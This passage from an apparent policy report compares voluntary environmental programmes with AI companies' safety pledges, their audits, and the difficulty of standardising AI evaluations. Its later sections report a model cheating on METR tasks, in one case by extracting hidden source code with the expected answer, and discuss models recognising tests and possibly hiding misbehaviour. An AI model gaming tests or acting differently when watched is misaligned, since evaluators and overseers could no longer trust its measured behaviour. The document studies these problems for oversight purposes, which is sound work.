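|---|---|---|
| Average time, finished rules | 1,013 days (12 rules) | 1,108 days (150 substantial EPA rules) |
| Median time, finished rules | 777 days | 872 days |
| Average, counting three pending rules as finished at the end of 1996 | 1,129 days | 1,108 days |
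| Challenged in court | At least 6 of 12 | 26% of EPA rules from 1987–91; 35% of significant rules under two major statutes from 1980–91 |

The three months that negotiation appears to save may only reflect how the time was measured. The count for negotiated rules began when the EPA announced the talks, while the count for other rules began when they entered the agency's internal tracking system, which is usually earlier. An official review had claimed a much larger saving, but its figure came from a study that included only four negotiated rules, all unusually quick.

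The promise that negotiation would reduce lawsuits rested on even weaker evidence. Officials and scholars had repeated for years that 80% of EPA rules ended up in court. Coglianese traced the figure to speeches by an EPA administrator and found that it was a rough staff estimate with no analysis behind it. The true rate was lower, which left negotiation little room to reduce litigation.

Twelve rules are too few to show that negotiation causes lawsuits. If each rule had a 35% chance of being challenged, six or more of the twelve would be challenged about 21% of the time. According to the same official review, only 20% of negotiated rules were challenged. At that rate, six or more challenges would happen only about 2% of the time. The data are therefore strong evidence against the promised improvement, but they can't show whether negotiation had no effect or made challenges somewhat more likely.

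Philip Harter, a lawyer who had helped to develop the method, called the findings "meaningless". He objected, among other things, that one rule, on leaks from chemical equipment, had taken five years because Congress rewrote the law during the work. Coglianese accepted this but replied that new laws delay ordinary rules too. Leaving out the equipment rule cuts the average for negotiated rules from 1,013 days to about 940, and leaving out the farmworker rule as well cuts it to about 780. An average that changes this much when two rules are removed is a poor basis for strong claims by either side, but dropping slow rules from only one group would be unfair.

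The dispute continued for several years. In *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking*, Coglianese (2001) lists three criticisms from Harter: that the study measured time wrongly, that it ignored differences between lawsuits, and that negotiated rules were better in any case. Coglianese rejects all three and says Harter had no credible evidence for the last.

Harter's second point has some merit. Several companies sued over a negotiated rule on cleaner petrol, and the EPA settled some of the cases with small corrections, such as a new baseline for one refiner. Counting lawsuits gives such a case the same weight as one that overturns a rule. But the count is equally crude for ordinary rules, so this may not bias the comparison. One of the petitioners, an association of tank truck operators, had no representative in the talks, and a consensus does not prevent objections from people who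 took no part in it.

The least settled question is still whether negotiation produces better rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* (2006) describes a study in which participants in negotiations were happier with the final rule and the information behind it than people who had commented on ordinary rules, but they also had to spend substantial time on the process, including in meetings. Their satisfaction has some value, but people who have spent months on a text may be inclined to think well of it. The same overview reports that a 1999 study again found that negotiation had no discernible effect on the time between a proposed and a final rule.

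The choice of which rules to negotiate should have favoured negotiation in these comparisons, because the 1990 law requires agencies to consider whether only a limited number of interests are affected and whether agreement is reasonably likely. If agencies followed it, they negotiated the easier rules and still saved little or no time. There is no good evidence that seeking everyone's consent first gets a rule finished sooner.

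### How a selection effect inflates a programme's results

Voluntary programmes are harder to study because firms decide for themselves whether to join. Suppose that 50 companies join a programme to reduce pollution and cut their emissions by 20% over five years, while 50 companies of similar size in the same industries don't join and cut theirs by 18%. Most of the members' reduction would probably have happened anyway, through newer equipment, higher fuel prices or other laws, and the programme explains at most 2 of the 20 percentage points.

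The programme may not have caused even those 2 points. If the members were already improving slightly faster before they joined, the gap may just be a continuation of that trend. Researchers therefore also compare the two groups' earlier trends, or look for a factor that affected whether a firm joined but did not otherwise affect its emissions.

The limit of 2 points assumes that the programme did not affect the outsiders. If members shared a cleaner technique with everyone, the outsiders' 18% would include some of the programme's benefit, and the comparison would understate that benefit.

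Chance differences between firms can also hide an effect. If firms' reductions have a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between the averages of two groups of 50 has a standard error of 15 × √(2/50) = 3 points. The researcher would need about 450 firms in each group to distinguish a 2-point effect from zero.

### Three environmental programmes

In 1991 the EPA asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. The programme, known as 33/50, had no penalties, and total releases reached the 50% goal a year early. But cuts that companies had made between 1988 and the EPA's request also counted towards the goal.

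Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, compared participants with non-participants among 123 chemical firms, correcting statistically for the decision to join. They estimated that participation reduced releases by about 28% between 1991 and 1993. Firms were more likely to join if they stood to gain from public recognition or from avoiding liability and future regulation, which is consistent with the threat argument.

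Later work made this result much less certain. Two of the 17 chemicals damage the ozone layer, and the Clean Air Act was already forcing companies to phase them out. Gamper-Rabindran (2006), in *Did the EPA's Voluntary Industrial Toxics Program Reduce Emissions?*, excluded those two and no longer found a reduction in the chemical industry. Vidovic and Khanna (2007) attributed the decline in releases to a trend independent of the programme. Bi and Khanna (2012) then matched participants with similar non-participants and again found a reduction. Because the results depend so much on the choice of chemicals and method, the safest reading is that 33/50 reduced releases by less than its headline result suggested, and may not have reduced them at all.

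The evidence on Responsible Care is more discouraging. The main American chemical association began the programme in the late 1980s, after the 1984 Bhopal disaster in India, and made its codes of practice a condition of membership. At first the programme required no outside audits and set no explicit penalties. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed about 3,600 facilities and compared their toxic emissions with those of similar facilities in the same sector. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and in some estimates they improved more slowly. Emissions are an incomplete measure of the programme, however, because its codes also covered matters such as transport and emergency planning.

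That weakness mattered, since Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) estimated that members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants. In a companion study, they found that membership made accidents roughly two-thirds less likely. Both estimates depend on how well the method corrects for the decision to join. If they are right, the programme reduced accidents but failed to reduce pollution. Firms may have followed the parts of the code that benefited them, because an explosion destroys the company's own plant while routine pollution mostly harms its neighbours.

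The third programme, Climate Challenge, was an agreement between the US Department of Energy and electric utilities to limit greenhouse gases. Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2010), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied 133 utilities from 1995 to 2000. Participants as a whole reduced their emissions no more than non-participants, but those that joined at the start made larger reductions than those that joined later, whose membership seems to have been largely symbolic.

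Early joiners also faced more political pressure from their states, which might have made them cut emissions even if they hadn't joined. The study is therefore better evidence that late joiners free-ride than that the programme worked for early joiners. Growing membership can be a bad sign if the newcomers want the programme's reputation without doing what it requires.

*Assessing the Performance of Voluntary Environmental Programs* (Darnall and Sides, 2008) is a meta-analysis that pooled nine studies covering more than 30,000 firms. On average, participants did not improve more than non-participants, and the results were worst where firms monitored themselves. The studies measured different things, so the average hides a lot of variation. *Reality Check*, a collection of case studies edited by Morgenstern and Pizer (2007), found slightly better results, with a typical gain of around 5% and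 33/50 as a doubtful exception.

### Conditions that recur where programmes work

The evidence is strongest for outside checks. To be certified under ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, a firm must be audited by an independent body. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, found that certified American facilities reduced their pollution more than uncertified ones. The standard sets no emissions limits, so auditors check a company's procedures, not its results. It is encouraging that such a check may still have reduced pollution, though companies that volunteer for an audit may be unusually well run.

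Sanctions affect who joins as well as how members behave. Lenox and Nash (2003) compared four trade association programmes and found that those without a real threat of expulsion tended to attract the dirtier firms in their industries, which had the most to gain from a good name. A programme with such a threat attracted cleaner ones. Four programmes are a small sample, but the result is consistent with the theory that firms join and then neglect a standard when breaches go unpunished.

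The threat of regulation helps to explain why firms joined 33/50 and why early members of Climate Challenge made larger cuts, but the evidence on threats is mixed. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American facilities that had promised to police their own compliance with environmental law. Facilities kept the promise more often when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and less often when they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment. Steady inspection seems to work better than a single threat, perhaps because a company that signs up only to escape an immediate penalty may lose interest once the danger passes.

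Outside audits and penalties often occur together, and governments and trade associations do not assign them at random. The studies therefore don't show how much an audit would achieve without penalties, or how much penalties would achieve if no one checked for breaches.

### How far the results carry over to AI

The first obstacle is that only six companies signed the White House accord. If a researcher could find six similar companies that had not signed, and results varied as much as in the pollution example, the standard error would be about 9 points. The researcher could then distinguish the accord's effect from chance only if it were nearly 20 points. Most environmental programmes have had far smaller effects.

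Finding six similar companies that did not sign the accord would be difficult. Most of the leading American developers signed, and the remaining candidates include Chinese companies under different laws and smaller firms that do not train frontier models. A comparison with them would reflect many differences besides the accord.

Pollution is also much easier to measure than AI risk. American law requires large facilities to report their releases of listed chemicals every year, whether or not they belong to a programme. The reports contain errors, but researchers can use them to compare thousands of plants in the same units. AI risk has no agreed unit. The harms that most concern governments are rare or have not happened, so a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that a standard worked. Counts of smaller incidents can also mislead, because a company that looks hard for problems and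 reports them honestly will seem worse than one that does neither.

So we can't use the size of the effects on emissions to predict the size of any effect on AI. The warnings about method apply much better. If a developer signs a pledge to test its models and then tests them, it may have been doing so already. Developers will probably also be tempted to sign and then cut corners out of sight. The experience of Responsible Care is a reason to study promises that protect the company itself, such as guarding its models against theft, separately from those that mainly protect other people.

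Researchers could learn more by comparing commitments within the same company. If a developer keeps the commitments that outsiders can check and neglects the others, differences between companies cannot explain the pattern. Governments could also introduce outside audits for some commitments before others, ideally in random order, and compare the results. This would work even with a handful of firms, but it would show only whether they kept their commitments, not whether anyone was safer.

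In the IETF's records, documents without an endorsement attracted little conflict, and working groups used them to publish ideas that were too new or too controversial to become standards. A government could likewise publish trial evaluation protocols early, let laboratories find the faults, and postpone deciding which one to endorse. That decision would still be contested, because a test that affects which models companies can sell will benefit some of them and harm others.

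## Audits of AI companies' voluntary commitments

There are too few frontier developers for a statistical study like those economists made of polluting firms. Researchers can still go through a company's pledge line by line and look for evidence that the company kept it. Several groups have done this, mainly for the commitments companies made to the White House from 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Most of these pledges are looser than a technical standard because they name a goal and leave the method to the company, so the auditors had to decide what counted as keeping a pledge.

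### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in July 2023. Eight more followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House listed eight commitments in a three-page document but did not say what would count as keeping them, and it assigned nobody to check.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each, using only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers scored every case separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple scored lowest at 13%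 (four indicators).

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | 55% |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 53% |
| Attack models to find their faults, a practice called red-teaming | 35% |
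| Help to address society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23%, depending on how Palantir counts |

The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, took the top six places. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Part of this gap comes from the scoring method. Amazon and Anthropic, for example, each got two points (almost 7 percentage points) just for belonging to the Forum, whose members share information with one another.

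The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the September group averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the pledge better, which would be a selection effect.

### One commitment, from wording to score

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The White House text contained three requests, and Wang and colleagues made each one an indicator.

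| What the company promised | What earned the point | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| To limit access to weights to staff whose jobs require it | A statement that access to the weights in particular is restricted, not just access to data or code | 0 | 1 |
| To run a robust programme for detecting insider threats | Evidence of a programme that covers its models or AI services | 1 | 0 |
| To keep the weights in an "appropriately secure environment" | Security controls specific to weights, not general good practice | 1 | 1 |

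Anthropic did not get the point for restricting access to weights because it had described its tools for managing access without saying that they restricted access to weights. OpenAI got the point for describing an internal service that controls access to sensitive resources, including weights. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft each scored two out of three (67%), and no other company that trains frontier models scored higher.

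The paper's summary gives an average score of 17% for this commitment, with 11 companies at zero, while its detailed results give 23%, with ten at zero. The figures differ because the summary counts Palantir, which does not train frontier models, as a zero, while the detailed results give it full marks by default. Neither treatment makes much sense for a company with no frontier model weights to protect. Without Palantir, the average is about 18%.

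### Disclosure is not conduct

Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the pledges did not oblige companies to publish anything. A company gets the points for publishing a good description of its security, whether or not its staff follow the procedures, and scores zero if it guards its weights carefully but publishes nothing about how it does so.

The low scores on weight security probably reflect secrecy more than neglect. Weights are expensive to produce, so companies have reason to protect them, and publishing details of that protection could help a thief. The pledge also covered only proprietary and unreleased weights, and some companies that scored zero, such as Meta and Stability AI, had released the weights of the models that the audit scored.

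The high score for marking AI-generated content needs a similar correction. Eight of the 16 companies did not make audio or images and automatically received full marks. They got four points each, as many as Apple earned in total. The other eight averaged 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert review for governments, gives the same ranking, with companies most committed to marking content and least committed to protecting model weights. This ranking describes what companies publish more reliably than what they do.

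The audit also can't show what the companies would have done without the pledge. The search for evidence went back to the start of 2023, six months before anyone signed, so a company could earn points for things it was already doing. The EPA's 33/50 programme had the same flaw. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would surely have done anyway to sell the models.

Vague wording in the commitments made some points easy to earn. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected. Wang and colleagues chose to credit any constructive step, and they question whether such general promises mean much.

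The 2023 commitments have a written text and signatures. The audit provides good evidence of which companies documented their work and weaker evidence of which ones kept their commitments, but no evidence about harm.

### What companies promised at Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 were more demanding. Sixteen companies signed at first, and the number later rose to twenty. They promised to assess their models' risks, including before deployment, and to set thresholds above which they would consider a severe risk intolerable unless they reduced it. They also agreed, in extreme cases, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" (quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). By the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, each company was to publish a safety framework explaining its approach.

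Twelve companies had published a frontier AI safety framework by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). More than half of the frameworks date from 2025, which suggests that the deadline agreed at the Seoul summit had some effect, although Anthropic and OpenAI had similar policies before the summit.

The other eight signatories, 40% of the total, had published no framework by late 2025, breaking the Seoul promise that was easiest for an outsider to check. They were IBM, Samsung, Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI). Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had none in mid-2026, two years after they signed.

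### What reviewers found in the frameworks

The most detailed review comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

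Low scores were likely, because the reviewers compared a new field with industries that have managed serious risks for decades. They therefore also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing provision on every criterion. This is a good reply to companies that call stronger commitments impractical. The figure is probably a little too high, because it uses the highest of twelve scores on each criterion, and some of those may reflect generous marking.

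Many of the frameworks' weaknesses concern decisions that would cost a company money. The companies often wrote that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, and it was unclear who would make the final decision. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. None described a process for finding kinds of risk it had not already listed.

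Stelling and colleagues graded only the text of the frameworks, so a company could score well and then not follow its framework. They cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document describing a model and its test results, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

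Different audits can rank the same companies differently, so a company can usually find one that ranks it favorably. SaferAI's review gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while the AI Lab Watch project gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI looked only at the frameworks, where Meta had made more explicit commitments, but AI Lab Watch also considered other evidence, such as safety research.

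### The AI Safety Index

The best-known ranking is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on nine companies and 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The overall score is an average on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and a C 2.0.

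| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded |

Companies were weakest on existential safety, which includes plans for keeping control of very advanced AI. None received a grade above D+.

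The Future of Life Institute says the index is meant to create reputational pressure for higher standards. Two of the indicators are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. A company could therefore run a careful safety programme and still lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy.

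The experts' individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much they disagreed. Their disagreement matters because some companies scored very close to a grade boundary. OpenAI's score is 0.02 below a C+. If the six areas count equally, one expert raising one of OpenAI's grades by a full letter would add 1/42, or about 0.024, enough for OpenAI to keep the C+ it had in December. Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04. Headlines about small changes in grade therefore deserve little attention, although the gap between Anthropic and Mistral is much too large to explain in this way.

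Grades are also hard to compare with those in the previous edition, which *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced in December 2025, because the institute has since added indicators on safety incidents and military use. A company's grade could therefore fall without any change in its conduct. Five of the nine companies answered the latest survey, and all three that failed were among the four that didn't. Those three may be less careful, or the experts may have had less evidence in their favour.

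eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns readers that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use. A business choosing between two models would learn more from tests of the models themselves. The index is more useful for following what companies promise, and on that subject its main finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

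### When a company changes its own pledge

An auditor checks whether a company kept its promises, but the company can usually change them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards, until version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic wanted to avoid slowing its development, and that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

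The condition is based on an argument about competition. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for a year. The rival reaches the same point after three months, so the pause delays the most advanced AI by only three months, and the company that paused ends up nine months behind. If the rival is also less careful, the public may be worse off.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since said that they would support slowing or pausing development. According to the Future of Life Institute, they would do so only if well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on terms that others could verify, a condition that reflects the same free-rider problem.

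The index's experts accused the companies of "moving goalposts" and wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute wants Anthropic to restore its commitment. Stelling and colleagues, whose review predates version 3.0, had warned that companies that measure their risks against their competitors' could all weaken their standards together. If four companies are within weeks of one another, none has a significant lead, so a pledge with Anthropic's condition would not require any of them to pause, however dangerous their models were.

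Anthropic's argument is a good one against an unlimited promise to pause alone, but it is a weaker defence of the new condition, because Anthropic itself judges whether its lead is significant. A pause would also keep Anthropic's own unsafe model from the public, whatever its rivals did. A promise to pause matters most when competition makes pausing hard, and the new condition lifts Anthropic's promise in that situation.

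xAI's case shows how a revision can frustrate an audit. Its draft framework set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyber skills. The final framework, published in August, left the thresholds out, so anyone who audited xAI against it would have found no breach. The draft was not binding, and there may have been technical reasons for the change.

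Revisions can also improve a policy. Google DeepMind's latest framework covers manipulation and the use of models inside the company, which earlier versions did not. Anthropic's new policy includes commitments to outside audits, and the experts still gave it the best grade of any framework. A policy that nobody could change would soon be out of date. Stelling and colleagues therefore accept revision itself but object when companies revise without listing the changes and giving reasons.

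California's law on frontier models adds some pressure, with fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework. It is unclear what counts as a violation, and a company that fears the fine could respond by promising less.

No outside body had to approve any of these revisions. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six ways of governing AI, from state rules on sentencing software to the EU's AI Act, and considered the companies' voluntary commitments the weakest institutional design. This is one analyst's judgement. Rost also points out that companies chose to make the commitments voluntary, so their weakness does not necessarily come from the technology.

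### How to write a pledge that outsiders can check

Wang and colleagues propose that future commitments be precise, targeted and publicly verifiable. A precise commitment states its goal and the evidence that would show the company had met it. A targeted commitment fits the company's business. Palantir, for example, would not promise to protect model weights, because it has none. The White House used targeted commitments in 2024 to address sexual images made without consent, giving Meta and Microsoft different tasks because the two companies run different services.

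For verification, they suggest that each company publish a report six months after signing, listing what it did for each commitment and, ideally, what it changed because of the pledge. This would give auditors some of the evidence they now lack about whether the pledge caused the company's actions. They also praise Anthropic for a web page that matches its actions to its various commitments, but a company's own account needs checking. Salesforce, for instance, claimed credit for a programme that rewards people who find security flaws, without saying that it covered the company's AI systems.

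A developer could rewrite the promise to limit access to weights as a commitment that no more than 50 named employees can copy the weights of its leading model, that it logs every access, and that an outside auditor inspects the logs twice a year and publishes a yes or no. The public would learn whether the company kept its promise, with very little revealed that could help a thief. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* recommends outside checks of this kind for whole frameworks, because it is often unclear whether companies follow them. The auditor would need enough independence to publish a "no", which is harder to guarantee if the company chooses and pays the auditor.

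The three proposals don't cover revision, so a company could still replace a precise and verifiable promise a week before breaking it. Anyone judging a later pledge, such as the White House accord of September 2026, should also ask how much notice a company must give before changing the pledge, and whether the old text still applies to models already in training.

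## Measurement studies: can AI evaluation protocols be standardised yet

An auditor can confirm that a developer kept its promise to test a model, but this is of little use if a small change in the test would have produced a very different score. The European committee's delays suggested that the subject of a standard can delay work more than the committee's rules do, and AI testing may be such a subject. If evaluators can't yet get stable and meaningful results, neither a mandate nor a voluntary process will produce a good evaluation protocol.

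### Two scores for one model on one day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games from ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation. A model has to work out the rules and the goal of each game by playing. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one set-up and 99.9% with another on the same day, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. A run goes roughly like this:

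1. The harness sends the model a text version of the current screen.
2. The model reasons privately, then replies with a move and sometimes a few notes.
3. The harness makes the move in the game and sends the new screen.
4. After many moves the record becomes too long for the model to read at once, and the harness has to shorten it.
5. The evaluator compares the number of moves the model used with the number that people needed.

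A model's score can depend on how much the test harness lets it remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Sol could still see its past moves and short notes, but the harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI then turned on two settings, one that keeps the reasoning and one that replaces old messages with a summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

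ARC Prize's two set-ups for Astra differ in much the same way. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning and summarises long conversations. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
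| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores are the best from each column, so they come from different effort levels. At maximum effort in both, the gap is 36 points instead of 37. But changing the effort level moved Astra's score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness, where it scored higher with no reasoning than with a little, and by only about 3 points in the other harness. A protocol therefore can't set these choices one at a time, because the effect of each depends on the others.

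ARC Prize reports both scores because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models through the same simple interface, while the Provider Adapter tests what a model can do with the features its maker built for it. OpenAI wants evaluators to use the settings in its own products. It has an obvious interest in higher scores, but its explanation is convincing because people mostly use the model with those settings. The product settings also matter more for judging danger, because someone planning an attack will not choose a harness that makes the model lose earlier information.

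Readers easily overlook differences between harnesses. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that Sol had scored in the Standard harness. The proper comparison was 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

Even the human score is open to argument. ARC Prize says that humans can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48%. Both can be true, presumably because a game counts as solvable if some people finish it, while the average also includes people who gave up or wasted moves.

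### What a protocol would have to fix

For this one test, two laboratories would have to agree on at least the following before they could expect the same result:

- the games, including whether developers have been able to practise on them
- the exact version of the model, its reasoning effort, and whether the published score is the best of several settings
- what the model remembers between moves, and what happens when the record gets too long
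- whether it may write and run code (in a third set-up Astra built its own puzzle-solving programs, and ARC Prize treats that result as belonging to the model and its tools together)
- the number of attempts, and any limit on moves or cost
- whether the score rewards finishing a game or finishing it in few moves
- which people provide the human comparison
- what counts as cheating, and how to score it.

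The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science offers a useful rule for dividing this list. Evaluators should always judge answers by the same criteria, but they may obtain the answers differently depending on the purpose of the evaluation. They should give every model the same prompt to find out which handles it best, but adapt the prompt to each model to find out the most it can do.

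### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found with GPT-5.6 Sol that scoring is harder to keep constant than that rule suggests. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, with length counted in hours of a skilled person's work. It gives the model software tasks of known length, fits a curve to how success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

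Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same harness, and the result depended on how METR scored those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
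|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

The rule for counting cheats can greatly change the result. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks and has three honest successes, four honest failures and three cheats. Its success rate is 30% if cheats count as failures, 43% (three out of seven) if they are left out, and 60% if they count as successes. The time horizon exceeds 16 hours only in the last case, because only then is the success rate above 50%. Sol's result moved much further than this, partly because METR has so few long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and leaving out the cheats left METR with no data on several of the most informative ones.

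The choice of rule also changes the ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under METR's usual rule. At 71 or 270 hours, Sol would have been far ahead of both.

All three rules are imperfect. Counting cheats as failures can understate a model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting them as successes mixes programming skill with skill at finding loopholes, which is worth measuring separately. Leaving them out is sound only if the tasks on which Sol cheated were like the others, which is unlikely if models cheat more on hard tasks.

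A standard could adopt METR's usual rule, but that would not standardise how evaluators detect cheating, and any cheat the evaluator misses still counts as a success. METR believes that the amount of cheating depends on the prompts and the wording of the tasks, and it did not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from the long-term trend and from other scores that OpenAI supplied that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. That conclusion may well be right, but it rests on expert judgement rather than on the protocol.

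### Faulty and short-lived tests

Even a perfectly specified procedure gives poor results if the test questions are flawed. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies long used to advertise their models. OpenAI audited 138 of them, chosen because models often failed them, and announced in February 2026 that at least 59.4%, or about 82 problems, had tests that wrongly rejected correct solutions. The rate probably doesn't hold for the rest, because the 138 were not a random sample, but those 82 alone make up 16% of the whole set. A model that wrote only correct code might therefore score well below 100%, and a very high score could mean that a model remembered the expected answers. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

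The research organisation Epoch AI also had to correct FrontierMath, its set of difficult mathematics problems. The corrected version of June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch deserves credit for publishing the corrections, but a standard that had cited the first version would have needed an amendment.

Good tests also soon stop being useful. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, all within about six months of the games' release in March 2026. The other harness left almost no room to measure further improvement. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* shows the same turnover across the field. The company's index of model ability uses nine tests, and its page lists another 14 as "legacy", several of them older versions of tests still in the index. Some may have been dropped because of faults rather than because models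 had mastered them, but either way a formal standard that named a particular test would soon be out of date.

Secret test questions stay useful longer because developers can't train on them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that people could use for good or harm. Scale AI developed it with the US government's AI testing office. Scale ran about 30 leading models on it, and the best answered about 67% correctly. But outsiders found many of the known faults in public tests by reading the questions. They can't do that with secret questions, so someone independent would have to inspect those in confidence.

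### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests that it is being tested. The International Network warns evaluators about this, and METR observed Sol reasoning about its test environment. Evaluators can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises a test, but a model may recognise one without mentioning it, and researchers do not yet have a reliable way to measure this.

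Models that behave differently when they recognise a test are a particular problem for standards, because a standard makes tests more alike. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years because their software detected the test conditions and reduced pollution only then. Volkswagen's engineers did this on purpose, but a language model could learn to do the same in training without anyone intending it. A published protocol that every laboratory follows word for word would give models many chances to learn to recognise it.

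Evaluators can vary the wording, keep some tasks private and make the test more like ordinary use. Each of these changes makes it harder for two laboratories to run exactly the same test. The laboratories can instead agree on how to choose and vary the tasks, but then they need more runs to tell whether a difference in results comes from the models or from the versions of the test.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved openly, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If a future model showed much less misbehaviour, METR would worry that the model had learned to hide it. METR thinks no ordinary pre-release test could rule this out.

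### The guidance that exists

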